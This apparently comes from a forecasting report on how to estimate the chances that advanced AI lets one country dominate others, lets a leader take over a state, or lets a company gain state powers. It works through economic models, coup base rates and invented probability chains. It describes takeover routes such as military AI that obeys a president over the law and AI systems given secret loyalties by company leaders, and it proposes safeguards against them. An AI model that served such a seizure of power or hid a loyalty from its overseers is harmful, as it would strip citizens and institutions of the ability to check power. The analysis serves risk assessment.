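A forecaster should make one estimate if the answer would be the same whoever gained power, and separate estimates if some plausible evidence or measure would change them by clearly different amounts. National dominance, domestic takeover and corporate control easily justify separate estimates. Splitting corporate control into planned and unplanned versions is probably justified too, because an audit for secret loyalties could expose a plot but would do little about a government that has simply become dependent on one supplier. Splitting every outcome by Mann's four sources of power usually isn't justified, since a successful takeover would involve several of them at once and few people could say what evidence would change the "ideological" share alone.

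The problems with splitting grow quickly as categories are added. Three outcomes, planned or unplanned, across four sources of power make 24 cases. A forecaster who gave each case 1% only because it seemed possible would reach a total of 24% if the cases were mutually exclusive. There would be little history to correct those guesses, because even categories as broad as "coups in mature democracies" contain almost no examples. The cases would also split up the sequences that worry Hadshar most, in which wealth leads to influence over the public and then to a seizure of power.

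A forecaster can use a finer grid to search for overlooked scenarios before giving a probability for each of the three outcomes. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) pairs four actors (states, enterprises, people and AI itself) with five forms of power (economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical), which makes twenty combinations to consider. The grid is meant to help policymakers foresee where AI might disrupt the existing balance of power.

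## Estimating the chance that one country dominates the rest

A forecaster can define national dominance as a checkable event in two main ways. The first is that, by a given year, one country produces more than a set share of world output. The second is that, by a given year, one country can make any other government give way on its defence or trade. Output is much easier to measure, but a large share of it doesn't guarantee control over other countries. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to Tom Davidson that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's, yet the United States can't dictate to either because both have nuclear weapons.

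Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" is closer to the second event, but a country could have one and never use it. Forecasters therefore have to specify whether the country must actually control the rest or only be able to.

The chance that one country dominates the rest depends on how large the leader's advantage is and how long it lasts, how fast technology spreads to other countries, whether rivals can deter the leader or retaliate, and whether the leader wants to dominate.

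The estimate also depends on what share of world output counts as dominance. In this report's own illustration, which uses invented growth rates, a country starts with 25% of world output and grows 30% a year while the rest of the world grows 3%. After *t* years, the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's is (1/3) × (1.30/1.03)^*t*. It passes half of world output in about 5 years, 90% in about 14 and 99% in about 24. Under these assumptions, the country is certain to pass half within ten years and cannot pass 99% in that time. If the rest of the world grew 15% a year by copying the leader, the country would need about 9 years to pass half and about 46 to pass 99%.

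### Davidson's two arguments

Davidson calls his Forethought essay on outgrowing the rest of the world speculative, and he deliberately sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

His first argument is about growth that keeps speeding up. Today's economies grow roughly exponentially, with output doubling about every 30 years, and two countries growing at the same constant rate keep the same relative size. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all the work that people do. A country could then spend its output on making more workers, who would produce more output to spend on still more workers, so the growth rate itself would rise. He notes that most economists don't expect such AI to speed up growth significantly. A forecaster who agrees with them can give this route a very low probability.

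Davidson's model for a country that neither trades nor shares technology is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. This is the curve that results when an economy's growth rate equals k times its output, so that an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Output becomes infinite at t = 1/(kY₀), and physical limits would obviously take over before then.

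If k is 0.03 and two isolated countries start with outputs of 1 and 0.5, they initially grow by 3% and 1.5% a year. After 30 years the larger one has grown tenfold and produces 92% of their joint output, and after 33 years it produces 99%.

Davidson also explains the effect as a lead in time. Suppose two countries follow the same accelerating path and the leader's economy is 50% larger. At 3% growth, the leader is about 14 years ahead. It stays 14 years ahead, but the ratio between the two economies rises as growth accelerates. Once output doubles every two years, the leader is seven doublings ahead, so its economy is 128 times as large. Davidson thinks output might double in weeks at the limits of technology.

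His second argument concerns resources that nobody owns yet, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that controlled the rest could dwarf every other economy. It's unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of the solar system, since the others would see the danger and claim their own share. But expansion into space could make a temporary lead permanent. A country with 90% of output would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and the others would catch up, unless it had already claimed 90% of the new resources.

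### How the objections change the first argument

Because other countries can trade with each other, Davidson raises the threshold for one country to pull away to more than half of world output. If the United States kept its present share of about 25% and all other countries traded with each other, the other 75% would behave like one larger economy and outgrow it. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could pass the threshold. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar gain would take the United States to about 70% and China to about two thirds. This is weak evidence, because Britain started from 1% and took four centuries to reach 8%. The United States and its allies together already have just over half of world output, but a forecast about "one country" shouldn't count an alliance.

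**Dependence on foreign suppliers** makes leaving the world economy expensive. No country can make advanced chips alone, and an American government that cut off trade would have to recreate the work of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines chipmakers rely on. Davidson isn't persuaded, because if a sudden break cut every country's output to a third, the leading country would still have more than half of what remained, and it would recover quickly if its output was doubling every year. It could also decouple gradually, or threaten to leave in order to negotiate better terms.

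He takes **the spread of technology** much more seriously. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades partly because they could adopt technologies without inventing them. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. A leading country that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would have to stop such copying, but its own companies would be competing to sell to foreigners.

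Davidson gives the example of a German factory. American AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. So American companies would sell their AI to German manufacturers, and German workers would follow the AI's instructions to build advanced robots in Germany. Those robots would build the next generation there too. Banning such sales would cost American firms a lot of revenue, and their customers could switch to Chinese competitors. It would also go against the commitment to democracy and trade that Davidson described to Filan.

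The last objection is that the first group to band together would set a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal players can band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. Anybody who foresees this may refuse to join the first group. Davidson replies that a shared ideology might hold a group together, and that a single country's government can stop its regions or companies from breaking away.

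He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading, and he doesn't know whether any country will make that effort. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc outgrowing authoritarian countries by extending today's export controls on AI chips. A group that had seized power at home could also impose the necessary restrictions, which is one way a coup would raise the chance of dominance.

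This economic argument does not cover Winter-Levy's point about nuclear weapons, and Davidson accepted that he should have addressed it. He answers that a country with such a large economic lead would also have a technological lead, and would probably at some point be able to destroy its rivals' ability to strike back. That is plausible, but it adds a condition to the argument, and the rivals would have a strong reason to act before they lost that ability.

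### Kokotajlo on head starts

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario AI 2027, thinks Davidson overestimates how much copying would help the followers, because leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed. If one country's AI systems made its technology advance at 100 times the normal pace, foreign engineers would still need months to buy a new product, take it apart and work out how to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Spies would also find less to steal, because once AI systems did the research, no human employee would know the secrets.

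He draws a much stronger conclusion than Davidson does. He thinks that with a large enough head start in an intelligence explosion ("years definitely, months maybe"), even a small country could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked or blockaded it. His hypothetical example is Israel. He also thinks the small country could win a war, because a six-month lead at 100 times the normal pace would equal about 50 years of ordinary military progress.

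Davidson first replied that copying should speed up as much as inventing, since the copiers would have AI too and would start with a finished product to study. But Kokotajlo assumes that only one country has superintelligent AI for some months, while Davidson had assumed that Germans could rent American systems or use slightly worse Chinese ones. Davidson then conceded that if the intelligence explosion was very fast, Germans relying on a Chinese model six months behind might well copy too slowly.

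Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagree about what happens next. Davidson expects rapid software progress to stall, after which other countries get AI that is about as good. If robots and factories still need years to multiply, those countries have time to catch up. He also thinks firms such as ASML could refuse a bad deal and wait for the second-placed AI company. Kokotajlo expects the growth in factories to overlap with the growth in intelligence. He thinks the leader could have more than half of the productive economy before anybody matched its AI, and could buy or outmanoeuvre companies that held out.

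The main question is therefore how fast physical capital can double. Davidson originally estimated that it would double about once a year just after AI matches human abilities. Kokotajlo's argument requires a rate closer to once every month or two. In the exchange, Davidson said it was hard to know whether the doubling time would fall below three months soon after the software explosion, and became somewhat more open to the possibility that it would.

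### Sytsma's simulations

Kokotajlo and Davidson argue from scenarios. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, instead models an early lead that can either fade or reinforce itself. Sytsma calls the second case a decisive economic advantage, in which the gap keeps widening and the follower can't realistically restore the balance in time. He doesn't claim that such a leader could coerce anybody.

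The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they deploy it and in how much hardware they have. The gaps are logarithms of ratios. Once the initial head start is over, and while hardware is plentiful, two equations govern the technology gap Δx and the deployment gap Δz:

- rate of change of Δx = λx·Δx + β·Δz
- rate of change of Δz = ρ·Δx + λz·Δz

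The term λx measures how the technology gap affects its own growth. If λx is negative, copying closes the gap; at −0.14, half of it disappears in about five years. If λx is positive, better AI helps the leader build still better AI, as in an intelligence explosion. The deployment gap tends to close by itself, so λz is always negative. β measures how much a bloc learns from using AI widely, and ρ measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use.

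The lead fades only if λx + λz is below zero and λx·λz is greater than β·ρ. If λx and λz are both −0.2, their product is 0.04. With β and ρ both at 0.1, β·ρ is 0.01 and the follower catches up. With both at 0.3, β·ρ is 0.09 and the gap widens, even though copying is equally fast in both cases. An intelligence explosion is therefore sufficient for a lasting lead but not necessary.

A shortage of chips and data centres slows deployment, but it can also protect the leading country. That country's higher income pays for more hardware, which allows more deployment, more learning and still higher income. Sytsma found that slow-moving investment delays the divergence between countries but doesn't usually prevent it.

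He then ran the model 4,000 times over 20 simulated years, drawing the uncertain quantities at random from wide ranges and giving the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The gaps closed in 20% to 24% of runs. About half the runs ended with the leader's income at least 100 times the follower's, and longer head starts made this more common. With fast-moving investment, the share of these runs rose from 46% after a 3-month head start to 62% after a 24-month one. In the remaining runs, incomes diverged slowly, and by year 20 the leader's averaged 1.3 times the follower's.

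Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in roughly five eighths of the runs, and a positive λx makes the lead self-reinforcing. This choice of range accounts for most of the result, so the result doesn't mean there is an 80% chance of divergence. Sytsma himself says the simulations aren't forecasts.

A forecaster can still use them by separating the runs with an intelligence explosion from those without one. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx. Given the range he used, roughly 78% of the runs with an intelligence explosion reached that gap, compared with about 5% of those without one. Somebody who thinks an intelligence explosion has a 20% chance would therefore put the chance of a hundredfold gap at 0.2 × 0.78 + 0.8 × 0.05, or about 20%, before allowing for anything the model omits.

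Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and works reliably, and he leaves out alliances and military responses. He had no historical evidence for β and ρ, so he let them range from 0 to 1. The income gap is also per person, so the leader's share of output depends on population. A hundredfold gap would give the leader 99% of the two countries' joint output if their populations were equal, but 96% if the follower had four times as many people.

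He also tested what happens if the follower responds once the leader is five times richer. Medium-strength restrictions on the leader's computing power and hardware investment prevented the hundredfold gap in 68% of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6% of those with one. Even 68% may be optimistic, because a bloc with a fifth of its rival's income might struggle to impose such restrictions.

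### How far ahead the leader is now

The United States currently leads in AI, and China is second. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. For each day, it finds the best Chinese score and calculates how long ago the leading American model was at that level. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

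The measurements for 2026 are similar. In May, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models, which anybody can download, had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is a fair proxy for China. By late in the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, Epoch put the Chinese model GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and tighter American controls might widen the gap to nine months.

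Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only cyber skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than the six to ten months through most of 2025. But The Decoder reports that in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the newer Chinese model Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading American models at attacking software.

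Other measures make the gap look trivial. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* cites a Bloomberg Intelligence comparison in which DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 on the benchmark LiveBench and Anthropic's scored 83.4. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives a gap of 2.7% between the best models from each country. Time is a better unit here, because the arguments about one country outgrowing the rest depend on how long a lead lasts and how fast the economy grows during it. All these figures compare released models, so a laboratory with a much better unreleased system would be further ahead than they suggest.

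Copying already keeps China much closer to the United States in AI than it would otherwise be. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American laboratories closely. It follows them partly through distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) and partly by reusing methods that Americans have already proved. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* also puts the gap at about six and a half months, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. Both estimates support Davidson's view that diffusion is powerful, at least while research in both countries still moves at roughly human speed.

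A seven-month lead in AI would not be enough for dominance unless growth became extraordinarily fast. Suppose it put the leader's economy seven months ahead of the follower's on the same growth path. If output doubled every year, the leader's economy would be 1.5 times the size of the follower's, or about 60% of their combined output. For the leader to reach 99%, output would have to double roughly every month, or every two months with a 14-month lead.

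The leader's desire to dominate is harder to measure. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, recounts asking people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies she looked at implied "the larger, the better". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants democracies to keep as large a lead as possible so that they have room to slow down safely. Although that isn't a wish to rule other countries, the measures it calls for, such as export controls and limits on distillation, are much the same as those needed to outgrow the world. A government could therefore create the conditions for dominance before anybody in it had decided to dominate.

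### A worked estimate

Suppose we want to estimate the chance that, by the end of 2050, one country controls the defence and trade decisions of all the others and no rival has a realistic prospect of ending that control. The table gives invented figures for two forecasters. The first finds Davidson's doubts about diffusion convincing, and the second is closer to Kokotajlo's view. The figures are not Davidson's or Kokotajlo's own estimates.

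| Condition, assuming all the earlier ones hold | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| By 2045, AI and robots can do nearly all work, and output doubles every year or faster | 40% | 40% |
| One country's lead is long enough, at that speed, to give it most of world output | 30% | 60% |
| Copying and trade don't close the gap | 50% | 90% |
| Nuclear deterrence, sabotage or a blockade doesn't stop the leader | 40% | 70% |
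| The leader's government uses its position to take lasting control | 50% | 60% |
| **All five** | **1.2%** | **9%** |

They agree about when powerful AI will arrive, but their final answers differ by a factor of more than seven. They disagree most about the length of the lead and the speed of copying, so they should discuss those questions first. If the event being estimated were only that one country keeps most of world output, both could stop after the third row, and their estimates would be 6% and 22%.

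A country whose economy has already far outgrown all others is more likely to defeat a nuclear deterrent than today's leading country is, so a forecaster who filled in the fourth row with today's world in mind would make the total too low. The chain also covers only one route to dominance. A country might use new weapons to disarm its rivals without outgrowing them first, and that route needs a separate estimate that excludes cases already counted here.

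Several kinds of evidence should change these figures:

- **The gap in months.** If it widens towards 13 or 14 months as the United States restricts distillation and chip exports, the second and third rows should rise. If China stays six months behind despite those restrictions, they should fall.
- **The speed of AI research.** A constant six-month gap becomes much more important if AI systems multiply the pace of research, so the gap shouldn't be read without it.
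- **How quickly robots and factories can build more of themselves.** A doubling time of about a year favours Davidson's view, while one or two months favours Kokotajlo's.
- **Where the new factories are.** If American companies sell their best AI abroad and most advanced manufacturing happens in other countries, the third row should fall. A ban on selling to allies as well as rivals would be a strong reason to raise it.
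- **The security of nuclear forces.** Reliable missile defence, or a way to track every submarine, would raise the fourth row. Evidence that rivals could sabotage the leader's data centres would lower it.
- **What governments say the lead is for.** A binding promise to share AI's benefits with other countries should lower the last row. Demands for political concessions in return for access to AI should raise it.

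## Estimating the chance that a few people take over a state

A general or president who wants unchecked control at home doesn't need a long lead over other countries, because the people who could stop them are fellow citizens. National dominance does require such a lead, so domestic takeover could happen in many more countries. Forecasters also have far more history of domestic takeovers to work from.

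Estimates of this risk often combine three kinds of event. In a military coup, officers use force or the threat of it to replace a government, usually within days. An executive coup, in which a head of state removes the checks on the office, is much slower. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that in Venezuela it took 10 to 20 years after Hugo Chávez came to power. The third kind, the entrenchment of an existing autocracy, may have no specific date.

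### Why each of them has needed other people

A military coup needs fewer active supporters than most people would guess. Davidson, speaking to Filan, cited *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side and to avoid killing each other, so a small faction can succeed if everybody else believes that it already has. The plot fails if the majority expect each other to resist. Forethought thinks coups, and even attempts, are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and assume that other soldiers are too.

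The plotters also need cooperation after they win. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it handed power back to a more democratic one.

An executive coup requires more people for longer. The leader depends on legislators, judges, party members and civil servants, and has to give them a justification they can defend in public, which rules out the most brazen moves. Officials can carry out an order slowly, refuse it or tell a journalist. Staff shortages also protect citizens, because governments often have too few people to use all their legal powers.

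Existing autocrats also depend on other people. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the Chinese Communist Party doesn't have absolute control over China, because many soldiers would refuse a truly terrible order and the party has to keep its workers reasonably happy. Its senior members probably also disagree a good deal, which limits what any one of them can do.

### What AI would change

AI removes these limits if it replaces the people who could refuse. Forethought doesn't expect this to happen by default, since many people would want government and military AI to follow the law as well as leaders' instructions. But a head of state often formally commands the armed forces and can give a respectable reason for demanding obedience. It is also hard to write rules for a constitutional crisis in which authorities disagree about what is legal. And a government that fears war may deploy the systems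 before checking them.

Today's military AI follows instructions, and its human operator is responsible for the legality of what it does. That arrangement stops working when there is no human operator. Davidson told Filan that current American law might permit robot soldiers that just obey the commander in chief.

A leader wouldn't have to automate the whole army to stage a coup. Davidson suggested that loyal systems could be as few as 10% of the total if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Treating full automation as a condition for an AI-enabled coup may therefore set the requirement much too high.

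Exclusive access to the best AI could help a leader take over even if every soldier was human. For example, a president might cite national security to put all advanced AI development under one agency, and let only a few officials use the strongest systems. Those officials would get superhuman help with election strategy, persuasion and finding legal loopholes, while the courts, the legislature and the opposition would have nothing comparable. This advantage could be decisive because executive coups are usually long contests of political manoeuvring.

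Forecasters should therefore look mainly at who commands autonomous weapons when estimating military coups, and mainly at who has access to the best AI when estimating executive coups. Either condition would help an existing autocrat to become entrenched. (Secret loyalties could give an outsider control of government systems, but company leaders are the people best placed to plant them, so they mostly bear on corporate control.)

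### What the historical record gives

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) introduced the dataset that most quantitative research on coups now uses, and which Powell and Thyne still update. They count illegal, open attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the sitting executive, and classify an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

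*Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation on irregular changes of leader, counts 245 removals by coup from 1950 to 2024. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* counts 491 attempts since 1950 across more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year). Dividing both counts by the number of country-years gives an average chance per country of about 4% a year for an attempt and 2% for a successful one. At a constant 2% a year, the chance of at least one success in 20 years is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%.

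Few countries face the average risk of a coup. LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, a project by master's students that covers 150 countries from 1980 to 2024, reports that over 90% of coups happened in non-democracies. If we assume that a tenth of the 245 successful coups were in democracies, and that democracies make up 40% of the country-years, the rate of successful coups in democracies is about 0.5% a year.

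That group still includes young and fragile democracies. Suppose a forecaster narrows it to 20 long-established ones, observed for 75 years each, and finds no successful military coup. A forecast of zero would be too low, because rare events do happen eventually. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction, adds one imaginary year with a coup and one without to the 1,500 country-years observed, which gives a chance of 1/1,502, or about 0.07% a year for each country.

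The choice of dataset also affects the estimate. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026, of which 472 were realised coups, 408 were attempts and 281 were conspiracies. Those 472 give nearly twice the rate of successful coups found in Powell and Thyne's data. The Cline Center starts five years earlier, but most of the difference presumably comes from its broader definition. Forecasters should also record which version of a dataset they used. In August 2026 Powell and Thyne added a tentative entry for an attempt in Niger and warned that larger updates would soon revise their data substantially.

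Powell and Thyne's data can't supply a rate for executive coups, because the dataset covers only attempts to unseat the sitting executive, and an executive coup is led by that executive. The dataset also counts a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for seven days, so success doesn't imply lasting control.

The closest thing to a reference class for executive coups is the record of democracies turning into autocracies. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest data from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project that scores countries using the judgements of thousands of experts. It finds that 44 countries are becoming more autocratic, compared with 12 in 2005. According to Democracy Without Borders, the new ones include the United Kingdom, Italy and the United States. Few people would say that Britain or Italy is close to a takeover, so the number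 of countries on this list is a poor guide to how likely takeovers are.

The number of democracies is more useful. It fell from 95 in 2016 to 87 in 2025, a net loss of about 1% a year. The true rate of breakdown must be higher, because some autocracies became democracies in the same period. However, Nord and colleagues say the 2025 figure could be anywhere from 74 to 95, allowing for borderline cases, so the fall is smaller than the uncertainty about the total.

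According to an online summary of their work, *global democracy returns to 1978 levels as autocratization accelerates*, 28 of the 44 countries were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those have already broken down. If that is right, a democracy on the list has had a roughly even chance of collapse. But the list leaves out countries such as Poland that declined and then recovered, so a democracy that has just begun to decline should be less likely to collapse.

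As for entrenchment, the number of closed autocracies, V-Dem's most autocratic category, rose from 22 in 2019 to 35 in 2025. All 13 additional ones had been electoral autocracies, which hold elections but are not democratic. Another 57 countries are still electoral autocracies, so very roughly 13 out of 70 became closed in six years.

| Event | Reference class | Rate per year | Chance over 20 years at that rate |
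|---|---|---|---|
| Successful coup | All countries since 1950 | 2% | 33% |
| Successful coup | Democracies, on the assumptions above | 0.5% | 10% |
| Successful coup | 20 long-established democracies with no past cases | 0.07% | 1.3% |
| Democracy becomes an autocracy (net) | All democracies, 2016 to 2025 | 1% | 18% |
| Electoral autocracy becomes a closed one | Electoral autocracies, 2019 to 2025 | 3.4% | 50% |

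The last row doesn't apply to China, which is already a closed autocracy. The relevant rate there is how often such regimes end. Nord and colleagues report that 70% of autocracies that begin to democratise succeed, and that 18 countries are democratising now. If AI helped autocrats entrench themselves, we would expect fewer countries to begin democratising.

### Does wealth protect a democracy?

Rich democracies have rarely collapsed, which is one of the main reasons for giving the United States a low starting figure. Western Europe and North America is still the only region in V-Dem's data where every country is a democracy. But democracy can still weaken in rich countries. The share of people in that region who live in liberal democracies, where courts and legislatures effectively check the executive, fell from 82% to 42% in a single year, mainly because V-Dem downgraded the United States.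 Hungary, a member of the European Union, now counts as an electoral autocracy.

The LSE students found that economic growth, inflation and poverty were fairly weak predictors of coups on their own. They think economic decline matters mostly because it weakens institutions, as when a government can no longer pay its army. If so, wealth protects a country through what usually comes with it, such as competent institutions and taxpayers the government can't safely ignore.

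Wealth from AI might not bring those things, because a government that lives off AI companies, like one that lives off oil, depends less on its taxpayers. Davidson makes the related argument that the Industrial Revolution favoured countries with educated, free populations, and he expects AI to make such a population less important to a country's competitiveness. Forecasters therefore shouldn't lower their estimate for a country just because they expect AI to make it rich.

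### Is the past a poor guide?

Every coup in these datasets needed the cooperation, or at least the inaction, of many people. If AI removes that need, the historical rates come from conditions that no longer hold. Davidson raises this objection himself, saying that the absence of military coups in mature democracies may not continue.

The objection is strongest for the countries whose history looks safest. A state that has a coup every decade already has soldiers who are willing to take part or stand aside, so loyal machines would add relatively little risk. In a long-established democracy, the coup rate is close to zero mainly because soldiers refuse, so replacing them could increase the risk by a much larger factor. Historical models do badly in such countries even without advanced AI. The LSE students' model missed the assault on the US Capitol in January 2021 and the storming of government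 buildings in Brazil two years later. The students explain that a model built on conditions such as military influence can't detect crises that arise from political rhetoric or the erosion of electoral norms.

One argument for a lower estimate is that AI doesn't remove everybody's reason to resist a takeover. Judges, legislators, generals, business leaders and voters would all lose power they hold now. Davidson's interviewer at 80,000 Hours pointed out that even within the Chinese Communist Party, the top thousand or so members might oppose controls that gave everything to a handful of people. Forethought adds that no leader can be sure of ending up in charge, so even powerful people have reason to want protections. It also thinks many potential plotters are opportunists who would try only if they had an easy opening.

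People who stand to lose from a coup have a reason to resist it, which is a good reason not to assume that automation leads straight to one. To succeed, they have to know whom the AI systems will obey, and they have to act while the army and the civil service still depend on humans. An executive coup makes this especially hard, because the leader can present each step as a legitimate use of existing powers. Filan observed that, at some point, those who resisted might be the ones carrying out the coup.

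Courts are not a reliable safeguard either. The LSE students found, to their surprise, that stronger judicial constraints on the executive were associated with a higher risk of coups. They suggest that ruling groups in some countries use the courts as a weapon. The finding may not apply to countries with independent judges, but it shows that a forecaster can't estimate the risk just by counting institutions.

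The objection and the reply are compatible if a forecaster splits the future into two cases. In the first, people can still stop a takeover by refusing to cooperate, so the historical rates are a reasonable starting point. In the second, refusal no longer works, so the forecaster has to judge directly whether anybody would attempt a takeover and whether the remaining opponents could stop it. The chain below does this for one event.

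### The choice of country

The LSE students found that, among ordinary risk factors, military influence in government was the strongest predictor of a coup, more than six times as important as the next strongest. A coup within the past five years was associated with a predicted risk about 10 percentage points higher. Both factors depend heavily on the country, as does the effect of AI.

Davidson thinks the risk of an executive coup is very large in China and Russia because their leaders have already completed at least half of the steps and could use their power to deploy loyal AI throughout society. He told Filan that the situation there sometimes feels a bit hopeless. Other countries could refuse to sell them powerful AI, or sell only versions that wouldn't help to centralise power, but he expects this would only delay the problem until China builds its own systems and sells them to other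 autocracies. He has more hope that people who still have some power in those countries will see the danger and outmanoeuvre their leader.

An executive coup in China might only cement the existing system, so a forecaster needs a rule for telling a takeover from entrenchment. A workable rule is to ask who loses power. It is an executive coup if one leader uses AI to escape the influence of other senior party members, and entrenchment if the same group keeps ruling but soldiers and workers can no longer threaten it. Without such a rule, two people who expect the same future for China could give very different estimates of the chance of a takeover.

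Combining countries can hide these differences. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a domestic takeover in the United States by some date is 10% and the chance of entrenchment in one particular autocracy is 40%. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.9 × 0.6) = 46%.

Most of that 46% comes from the autocracy. If new safeguards halved the American risk to 5%, the combined figure would fall only to 43%, even though the change would matter a lot to Americans. The 46% also isn't the chance of a "coup in at least one country", because the more likely of the two events isn't a seizure of power.

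The chance of at least one takeover also rises quickly with the number of countries. If twenty countries each had an independent 5% risk, the chance would be 64%. The risks are probably not independent, though, because a breakthrough in autonomous weapons would raise the risk in many countries at once. If each country's risk were still 5%, this correlation would make the chance of at least one takeover lower than 64%, but would make several takeovers more likely.

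### A chain for one event in the United States

One event to estimate is that, by the end of 2046, a US president has stayed in office for at least a year after the lawful end of his or her term, and neither Congress nor any court or state government can enforce a decision against the president. This excludes military coups and takeovers by company leaders, which need separate estimates. It also excludes a president who escapes every check but leaves on time, but it makes the event easy to verify.

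The percentages below are invented. Most of the evidence in the last column would come from adopting countermeasures that Forethought recommends.

| Condition, assuming all the earlier ones hold | Chance | Evidence that should raise it | Evidence that should lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2040, AI and robots can do most of the work of soldiers, police and officials | 50% | Robot units that operate for weeks without human help | Long delays in robotics |
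| The government deploys them so widely that people refusing orders could no longer stop a president | 50% | A war, or mass replacement of officials under emergency powers | A law that leaves any use of force at home to humans |
| The systems put the president's orders above the law, or the president's circle has far better AI than anyone else | 30% | A single secretive national AI project | Independent tests with unlawful orders; equal access for Congress |
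| A president tries to stay in office unlawfully | 40% | A president defies a final court ruling | Leaders of both parties publicly support limits on military AI |
| Courts, Congress, the states and rival elites fail to stop it | 60% | Congress gives up its oversight of military AI | Several officials have to approve large operations, and an off-switch works independently of the AI |

Multiplying the five gives 1.8%. This is the chance that the event happens by the AI route.

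The president could also succeed when the first three conditions don't all hold. They all hold in 7.5% of cases. In the other 92.5%, a president would still need human cooperation or face opponents with comparable AI, so the forecaster can use historical rates. The table of reference classes gives 1.3% over 20 years for military coups in long-established democracies and 18% for the loss of democracy in democracies of all kinds. Neither class exactly fits a rich country with a long democratic record, but a figure of 3%, between the two, seems defensible. This adds 0.925 × 3%, or 2.8%, for a total of 4.6%.

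More than half of the total probability would therefore remain without loyal AI or exclusive access. A forecaster should answer 1.8% if asked about an AI-enabled takeover and 4.6% if asked about a takeover by any means.

The third condition deserves the most attention because the government can still decide whom its systems will obey. Doubling its probability to 60% would raise the total to about 6%. Changing it should also affect the fourth condition. If Forethought is right that many potential plotters are opportunists, the 40% is the chance that some president would take an easy opportunity, not a judgement of how many politicians want to be dictators today. It should therefore fall if safeguards make the opportunity less tempting.

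The 3% estimate should change with evidence about ordinary politics. Nord and colleagues report that the American score for legislative constraints on the executive fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in over 100 years, but that the country's elections remain stable "for now". Forecasters who trust those scores should probably go above 3%, while those who think the experts behind them are biased can rely on events instead. If a president's party lost a close national election and handed over power on time, that would be a strong reason to go lower. Forethought also expects AI to cause job losses and sharper geopolitical competition, and says such upheaval has coincided with more coups and backsliding in the past. If AI caused a steep rise in unemployment, the estimate should go up even if the army was still entirely human.

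## Estimating the chance that a company gains the powers of a state

Unlike a president, a chief executive doesn't command an army, and the largest companies are tiny beside a large country. A company could still gain the powers of a state in two ways, which need separate estimates. Its leaders could illegally seize control of a government or its armed forces, for example through AI systems with secret loyalties or with a private force. Or a government could come to depend so heavily on the company's tax payments, infrastructure or advice that it stops constraining the company.

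Observers could probably agree on the date of a seizure of power, which is a crime. It may be harder to tell when a government has become dependent on a company, because every step towards dependence can be legal and officials may never admit that it has happened.

### Why company leaders rarely seize power

Companies have occasionally arranged coups. Davidson told Filan that these were normally rich American firms operating in very poor countries, and gave the example of the fruit company behind the phrase "banana republic". Filan's example was Yevgeny Prigozhin, the mercenary leader whose troops marched towards Moscow in 2023 before he gave up. Davidson knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to take over a country.

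He thinks there are two reasons for that. First, weapons need soldiers, who are trained by the military and strongly committed to the law. Second, armies buy from many manufacturers, so several companies would have to conspire. AI could weaken both obstacles, because autonomous weapons don't need soldiers and the market for the best AI may shrink to two or three firms, or even one.

A company would have exclusive access to its best AI by default, whereas a president would have to intervene heavily in AI development to get that access. But a president can openly demand that military AI obey the commander in chief. Nobody would accept military AI that openly obeyed a chief executive, so a company's leaders would have to hide the AI's loyalty to them. Davidson therefore thinks a company coup would be technically much harder than an executive coup, and he isn't sure which is more likely overall.

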